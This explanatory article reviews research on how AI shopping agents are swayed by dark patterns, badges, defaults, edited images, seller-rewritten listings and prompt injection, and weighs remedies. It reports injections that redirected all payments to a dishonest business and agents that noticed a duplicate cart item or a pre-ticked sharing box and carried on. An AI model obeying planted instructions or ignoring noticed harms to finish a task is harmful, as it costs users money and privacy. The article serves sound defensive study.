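Agents sometimes noticed a problem and carried on anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed the duplicate item in its cart but still went to the checkout. In another task, an agent noticed that a box for sharing the user's information was already ticked and concluded that it had nothing to do there. Tang and colleagues attribute this to a focus on finishing the task, which is plausible, though a model's written reasons don't always reflect why it acted.

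Failure to recognize dark patterns probably explains only part of agents' errors, because agents still make many of them after being warned. When Cuvin and colleagues added definitions and examples of the tricks to the agents' instructions, GPT-5's error rate fell from 71 to 60 percent. Telling the agent which kind of trick was on the page and how to avoid it lowered the rate to 39 percent, still above the human rate of 31 percent. That test also assumed that the trick had already been correctly identified, but the models they tried as detectors did this at some point in only 63 to 73 percent of tasks. Ersoy and colleagues likewise found that agents fell for tricks 43 percent of the time even with specific instructions on how to avoid them.

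Another protection is to have the user watch the agent. In Tang and colleagues' study, each person did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent, doing the other eight. They could skip the rest of a recording if they disagreed with the agent, and letting it play counted as approval. The table shows how often participants avoided the tricks in six of the tasks.

| Trick | Working alone | Watching the agent |
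|---|---|---|
| Extra item in the cart | 70% | 100% |
| Preselected option | 33% | 80% |
| Trick question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure of information | 25% | 50% |
| Hidden information | 20% | 33% |
| Unnecessary registration | 40% | 25% |

The paper's text reports an improvement in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its figures show improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two. Only about 11 people did each task under each condition, so one person's result changes the rate by about nine percentage points. The large gains for preselected options and trick questions are more convincing than the small changes elsewhere.

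It isn't clear how much the people watching helped. Left to itself, Operator had avoided 11 of the 16 tricks and stopped to ask the user about the other five, which are the last five in the table. So most of the benefit may have come from the agent stopping to ask. For hidden information and unnecessary registration, most people then let it go ahead.

People who watched the agent also reported noticing fewer dark patterns, perhaps because they looked only where it was working. One said that the agent had picked a product and they "did not even see other ones". Those watching often avoided a trick by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. Stopping the agent protects the user even if nobody identifies the trick, but it also leaves the purchase unfinished.

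## When being swayed is acceptable and when it is dangerous

An agent could avoid most manipulation by ignoring every badge, default and recommendation, but it would also lose the help of the accurate ones. Whether it should follow a cue depends on how often the cue is right and how bad a wrong choice would be.

Suppose an agent is choosing between two products and a cue points to one of them. The cue raises the chance that the agent buys that product by D. The product is the better of the two with probability h, in which case switching to it gains the user g. Otherwise, switching loses the user l. On average, the cue changes the value of each choice to the user by

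D × (h × g − (1 − h) × l)

Suppose D is 0.4, a shift of 40 percentage points, and the user gains $2 when the cue is right and loses $2 when it is wrong. If the cue is right 70 percent of the time, it earns the user an average of 0.4 × ($1.40 − $0.60), or 32 cents per choice. If it is right only 10 percent of the time, it costs the user an average of 0.4 × ($1.80 − $0.20), or 64 cents per choice, even though the agent is no easier to sway.

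Following the cue helps on average when h is greater than l / (g + l). With equal gains and losses, the cue has to be right more than half the time. If a right choice gains $2 and a wrong one loses $20, it has to be right more than 91 percent of the time. D doesn't appear in this condition because it only scales the average gain or loss. Hypersensitivity therefore increases both the benefit of good cues and the harm of bad ones. Someone whose choices shift by 10 points would gain 8 cents where the agent gains 32, and lose 16 cents where the agent loses 64.

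The formula applies when right and wrong cues shift the agent's choices equally. If right cues instead shift them by 40 points and wrong ones by 10, the agent gains 50 cents per choice when 70 percent of cues are right and loses 10 cents when only 10 percent are. An agent whose choices shift by 10 points whatever the cue does worse in both cases, gaining 8 cents in the first and losing 16 in the second. So it is better to teach an agent to tell good cues from bad ones than to make it resist all of them. GPT-4o had some of this ability, since it gave audio experts' recommendations far less weight for a coffee machine than for headphones.

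### When someone chooses the cue

So far, h has been a fixed number, as if badges were placed on products at random. But a dishonest seller chooses where to put them, and can lower h by putting them on products that shoppers would otherwise reject, raise l by promoting the most overpriced products, and look for cues with a larger D.

It still makes sense to follow badges when a few of them are planted. If honest badges are right 70 percent of the time and planted ones 10 percent, an agent that follows every badge will be right more often than wrong as long as fewer than a third of them are planted.

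Sellers are more likely to plant false badges when badges work well. Suppose an extra sale is worth $10 to a seller, and a false badge costs the seller $1 per visitor in expected fines and complaints. If the badge shifts choices by 5 percentage points, it brings in 50 cents per visitor and isn't worth the risk. If it shifts them by 40 points, it brings in $4. Agents that are easy to sway may therefore make the cues around them less reliable over time. Experimenters who assign badges at random can't observe this effect.

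Sellers can also test and refine their cues. If the effects of possible labels follow a bell curve with an average of 10 percentage points and a standard deviation of 10, the best of ten labels will shift choices by about 25 points and the best of a hundred by about 35. Suppose finding the best of a hundred costs $500 and each extra sale earns $10. If 50 people use the agent and each visits the shop once, the label brings in $175, less than the search cost. With 50,000 users, it brings in $175,000. A widely used model is therefore a more attractive target than one with few users, even if it is no easier to sway.

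Users lose less when they can undo an agent's mistake, but only if they notice it. Suppose an unwanted protection plan costs $30, and cancelling it takes $2 worth of effort. If users notice and cancel the plan 60 percent of the time, the average loss is 0.6 × $2 + 0.4 × $30, or $13.20. If the agent lists every extra it bought, and users notice and cancel 95 percent of the time, the average loss falls to $3.40, about a quarter as much, even though the agent is just as easy to fool.

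### Three purchases

The table applies the formula to three purchases. The numbers are invented, but they show how much the stakes matter.

| Purchase | D | h | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Average effect on the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default among near-identical pasta brands | 0.9 | 0.5 | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0 |
| Preselected insurance add-on | 0.7 | 0.1 | $20 | $20 | −$11.20 |
| Planted endorsement of an investment fund | 0.05 | 0.1 | $500 | $5,000 | −$222.50 |

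The pasta default sways the agent most but does the user the least harm. Even if the shop always preselected the worse brand, the user would lose 9 cents a packet and could buy another brand next week. The default could matter much more to pasta makers, since the preselected brand wins nearly all the sales to agents, and that may be a problem for competition.

The insurance is worse because the seller controls the default and profits from it, and most buyers don't want the product. Agents also kept most of the preselected extras in SusBench. But the user can often cancel, and the agent can easily catch the problem because the user never asked for insurance.

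The endorsement shifts choices by only 5 points, an effect that most of the experiments described so far would probably miss. Yet it costs the user about twenty times as much as the insurance. The investor may never find out that another fund would have done better. The endorsement also looks like evidence that a careful buyer would consider, so the agent can't dismiss it as irrelevant.

A planted endorsement of a medical treatment could be worse still. The average loss in dollars understates the danger if the treatment could permanently damage someone's health. So even an agent that is hard to sway when buying groceries may be too easy to sway to be trusted with buying medicine.

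### Sellers who write for agents

In the mildest cases, product pages change without anyone necessarily trying to deceive an agent. Frey and Ethayarajh's Etsy study, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is the best evidence that this may already be happening. It measures usable information, which is how much a listing's text reduces uncertainty about an agent's decision, in bits.

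Frey and Ethayarajh trained a smaller model to predict the decisions of the agent, GPT-5 Mini. They used equal numbers of each decision, so the uncertainty without the text was one bit. Before ChatGPT's release, the text removed 0.645 bits of that uncertainty. Afterwards it removed 0.143 bits more, which roughly means that the probability the smaller model gave to the agent's actual decision rose from 78 to 86 percent.

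Several checks rule out simpler explanations. When the researchers had a model reword old listings, usable information rose by only 0.018 bits, so AI-assisted writing alone doesn't explain the change. Descriptions of medicines, which follow standard templates, showed no increase. Neither did listings for art and collectibles, whose buyers may dislike signs of AI.

The timing gives mixed evidence about intent. Usable information jumped soon after ChatGPT's release, declined, and rose again after the chatbot became able to search live listings in late 2024. The later rise fits with sellers adapting to AI shoppers. The early jump is harder to explain this way, because ChatGPT could then recommend products only from old training data. Frey and Ethayarajh suggest that sellers may have lost interest once they realized this, but that is speculative. The data also come from a single snapshot in November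 2025, so they include only the older listings that survived until then, which may differ from those that disappeared.

The study can't show what sellers intended, and its definition of a "mecha-nudge" doesn't require intent. More predictive listings seem to have sold better. Among listings created after ChatGPT's release, one more bit of usable information was associated with 82 percent more reviews, a rough proxy for sales. The figure fell to 15.5 percent after the researchers accounted for differences between sellers and the age of the listing.

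The change also may not harm users, because the decisions that became more predictable may be decisions to reject a product. "Junk" was among the words that made GPT-5 Mini's decisions easier to predict. If clearer listings help agents reject bad products, users benefit.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* tested whether rewriting a product's description to attract AI agents would increase its sales. The study first recorded how often three models bought each of eight products in a mock shop, over 200 trials per category. Another model was then given one product's features and its competitors' sales, and told to rewrite the description without inventing features. After the rewrite, the product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1.

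The effects behind these averages varied widely. Three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points with Gemini. A seller can test several versions and keep the best one, so the largest effects may be a better guide than the averages to what a seller who does this can achieve. But the gains may not last. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* found that an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its preference from products in the bottom row to those in the top row. After such a change, sellers would have to repeat their tests, and so would anyone defending against these tactics.

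The marketplace, rather than the seller, controls some of the most effective cues. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of being bought from 10 percent to between 20 and 43 percent, depending on the model. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price. Agents that follow these cues would serve their users fairly well if the marketplace gave the badge and the best positions to good products, but they would serve the marketplace instead if it sold both to the highest bidder.

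Images can also sway agents. Cherep, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Persuasion*, used an image-editing model to improve pictures of products, houses, hotels and job candidates, then asked nine models to choose one picture from each pair. A single edit raised a picture's chance of being chosen by 20 to 40 percentage points. Two of the three methods for refining the edits often added another 10 to 30 points.

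People responded similarly. In an experiment with 154 participants, the first edit raised a picture's chance of winning by 26 to 32 points, and only one method of refinement clearly added to that. A weakness for attractive pictures is therefore not specific to agents.

Refinement takes a lot of work at first, but Cherep and colleagues found that much of its effect could then be reproduced easily. They summarized the successful changes and had the editing model apply them in a single step. The resulting pictures did nearly as well as the refined ones for houses and hotels, and slightly better for job candidates. For products, this method did worse than simply asking for a more appealing picture, perhaps because kettles and shoes need different improvements.

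The edits were supposed to change only presentation, but some added luxury furniture to hotel rooms or put job candidates in formal clothes. The researchers acknowledge that the line between presentation and substance can be unclear. Brightening a photo of a hotel room is a nudge, but adding furniture that isn't there misleads the guest. An agent that picks the room may have made a bad choice even if it judged the photo sensibly.

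### The same agents under mild and hostile persuasion

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, compared how the same agents responded to milder and more hostile persuasion. In their simulated market, customers' agents ordered meals or home repairs from agents representing businesses. In the manipulation tests, some businesses added fake credentials, false claims of popularity or warnings about their rivals to their descriptions. Others tried prompt injection, either a basic version or a stronger one presented as an emergency.

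Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly every manipulation attempt. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, but the stronger injection worked on Gemini in the restaurant market. For GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, the injections often redirected every payment to the dishonest business. Fake credentials and popularity claims also increased the two small models' payments to it.

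These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how well current ones resist injections. They do show that a model that resists a hostile page can still be swayed by milder influence. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most resistant model, took the first offer it received in 93 percent of the runs shown on the web page for Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*. All the models that bought anything strongly favored the first offer.

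Taking the first of several equally good offers does no harm. But when a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the value that customers got from their purchases fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the agents' habit of taking the first offer contributed to the drop. With more unsuitable businesses to contact, an agent was more likely to receive a bad offer first. A business could exploit the habit by replying quickly, without deceiving anyone.

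Resistance to familiar tricks also doesn't guarantee resistance to new ones. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues generated about 30,000 negotiating tactics by computer. The tactics pushed sellers into a loss in 0.2 percent of negotiations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.5 percent with GPT-5 and 17.1 percent with Qwen3-4B. Those averages include many tactics that failed. An adversary would repeat the ones that worked, so the rate in a real attack could be higher.

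### Whether nudges and attacks differ in kind

Cherep told Dolan that people often confuse sensitivity to nudges with vulnerability to attacks. In his view, developers may be able to detect and remove attacks, but "nudges will always exist", so they need to train agents to choose well among ambiguous cues. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results fit this view, since it resisted the attacks in the simulated market but still took the first offer.

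For the user, though, the difference looks more like one of degree. In the formula, a planted order is a cue that is almost never right and that nearly always decides the choice when the agent obeys it. A false endorsement that shifts choices toward a product by 40 percentage points costs the user as much money as a planted order to buy it that the agent obeys 40 percent of the time.

Cherep's distinction is more useful for choosing a defence. A planted order has a recognizable form, because a kettle's description should not tell a shopping agent what to do. Software can therefore look for such orders without knowing anything about kettles, although it will miss some. A false endorsement looks just like a true one, so to remove only the false ones, the software would have to check whether the expert really made the recommendation. Removing all endorsements would also remove the honest ones.

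So Cherep's claim that attacks can be filtered out is plausible for planted orders, but less so for lies. The stronger injections in Magentic Marketplace mixed orders with false warnings about rival businesses. If a filter removed only the orders, the agent would still have to judge whether the warnings were true.

He is right that nudges will always exist, since something has to come first in every list, but sellers needn't control them. Software could shuffle the products and clear preselected boxes before the agent sees the page. The agent might still favor whatever came first, but no seller could exploit that. Shuffling would also hide a useful ranking, so it makes more sense when the seller controls the order than when an independent reviewer does.

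### Remedies and how far researchers have tested them

More reasoning reduced the effect of some nudges but not others, and it costs more, so it isn't a general remedy. Halimeh and colleagues conclude that organizations that delegate decisions to agents should treat the design of the pages those agents use as a matter of governance. For instance, a company could approve a few suppliers' websites instead of relying on its agent to resist nudges on every supplier's site.

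Stating the user's preferences has better support. Cherep and colleagues write that a stated preference worked "almost like" a hard rule in the test shop. But *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* found that telling agents to ignore position barely helped. Adding an instruction to put price first made them more sensitive to price and less swayed by the "Overall Pick" badge. Perhaps the agents never weighed position as a reason, so they had nothing to disregard.

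An adversary can also exploit a hard rule. If an agent always buys the cheapest product, a dishonest seller can advertise a low price and add a fee at checkout. A user's preference therefore works best when it concerns something the seller can't easily fake.

In their study of edited pictures, Cherep and colleagues tested a way to reduce the effect of the edits on an agent's choice. Before the agent chose, a model evened out irrelevant features of the two pictures, such as lighting and background. Three rounds reduced the advantage of the refined pictures more than one round did, but didn't remove it. The remedy also made the agents' choices depend more often on which picture came first. This greater dependence on order may be acceptable for two similar hotel rooms, because a nearly random choice does little harm.

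Another possible safeguard is for the agent to compare the basket with the user's request before paying and remove anything the user hadn't asked for. This should catch the preselected insurance, but it wouldn't catch a falsely endorsed fund that meets every criterion the user gave.

As a stronger check, the agent could repeat the choice with the products in a different order and without badges, then consult the user if its answer changed. Cherep and colleagues did part of this in their measurements, showing each pair of pictures in both orders and setting inconsistent answers aside. None of the studies described here tested either check as protection for a buyer. Choosing two or three times would be worthwhile for an investment but not for pasta.

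An agent could learn from machine-readable labels that the seller had preselected a box or paid for a product's position. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, a "sponsored" tag lowered a product's chance of being bought from 10 percent to 8 or 9 percent. But structured data alone won't remove the influence of presentation, because the agents still favored particular positions when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain ranked list of product data. None of these studies tested a label for defaults, and a dishonest seller would have little reason to add one unless the marketplace or the law required it.

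OpenAI and Anthropic also publish rules saying that their models should treat instructions in web pages and documents as information, not as orders. These rules address prompt injection directly, but the experiments here can't show how much they contribute to a model's resistance. The rules help little with nudges, because a "best seller" badge is already information, and the agent still has to decide whether to believe it and how much weight to give it.

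Huang and colleagues add that a rule such as "reject suspicious requests" covers only the tricks its writer can imagine. They recommend that developers use automated searches like theirs to find new tricks before adversaries do. That seems sensible, though they have not yet reported whether agents trained on the results resist tricks the search didn't find.

Microsoft recommends human oversight for expensive purchases and says agents should assist people rather than replace their decisions. The formula gives a rough idea of when to involve the user. If answering a question takes a minute, it costs someone who values their time at $10 an hour about 17 cents. That is too much to spend avoiding a 9-cent mistake on pasta, but reasonable if asking usually prevents an $11 loss on insurance.

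The endorsed fund is a harder case, because the user may find the endorsement as convincing as the agent did. The agent would do better to look for the recommendation on the endorser's own website before asking the user to approve the purchase.
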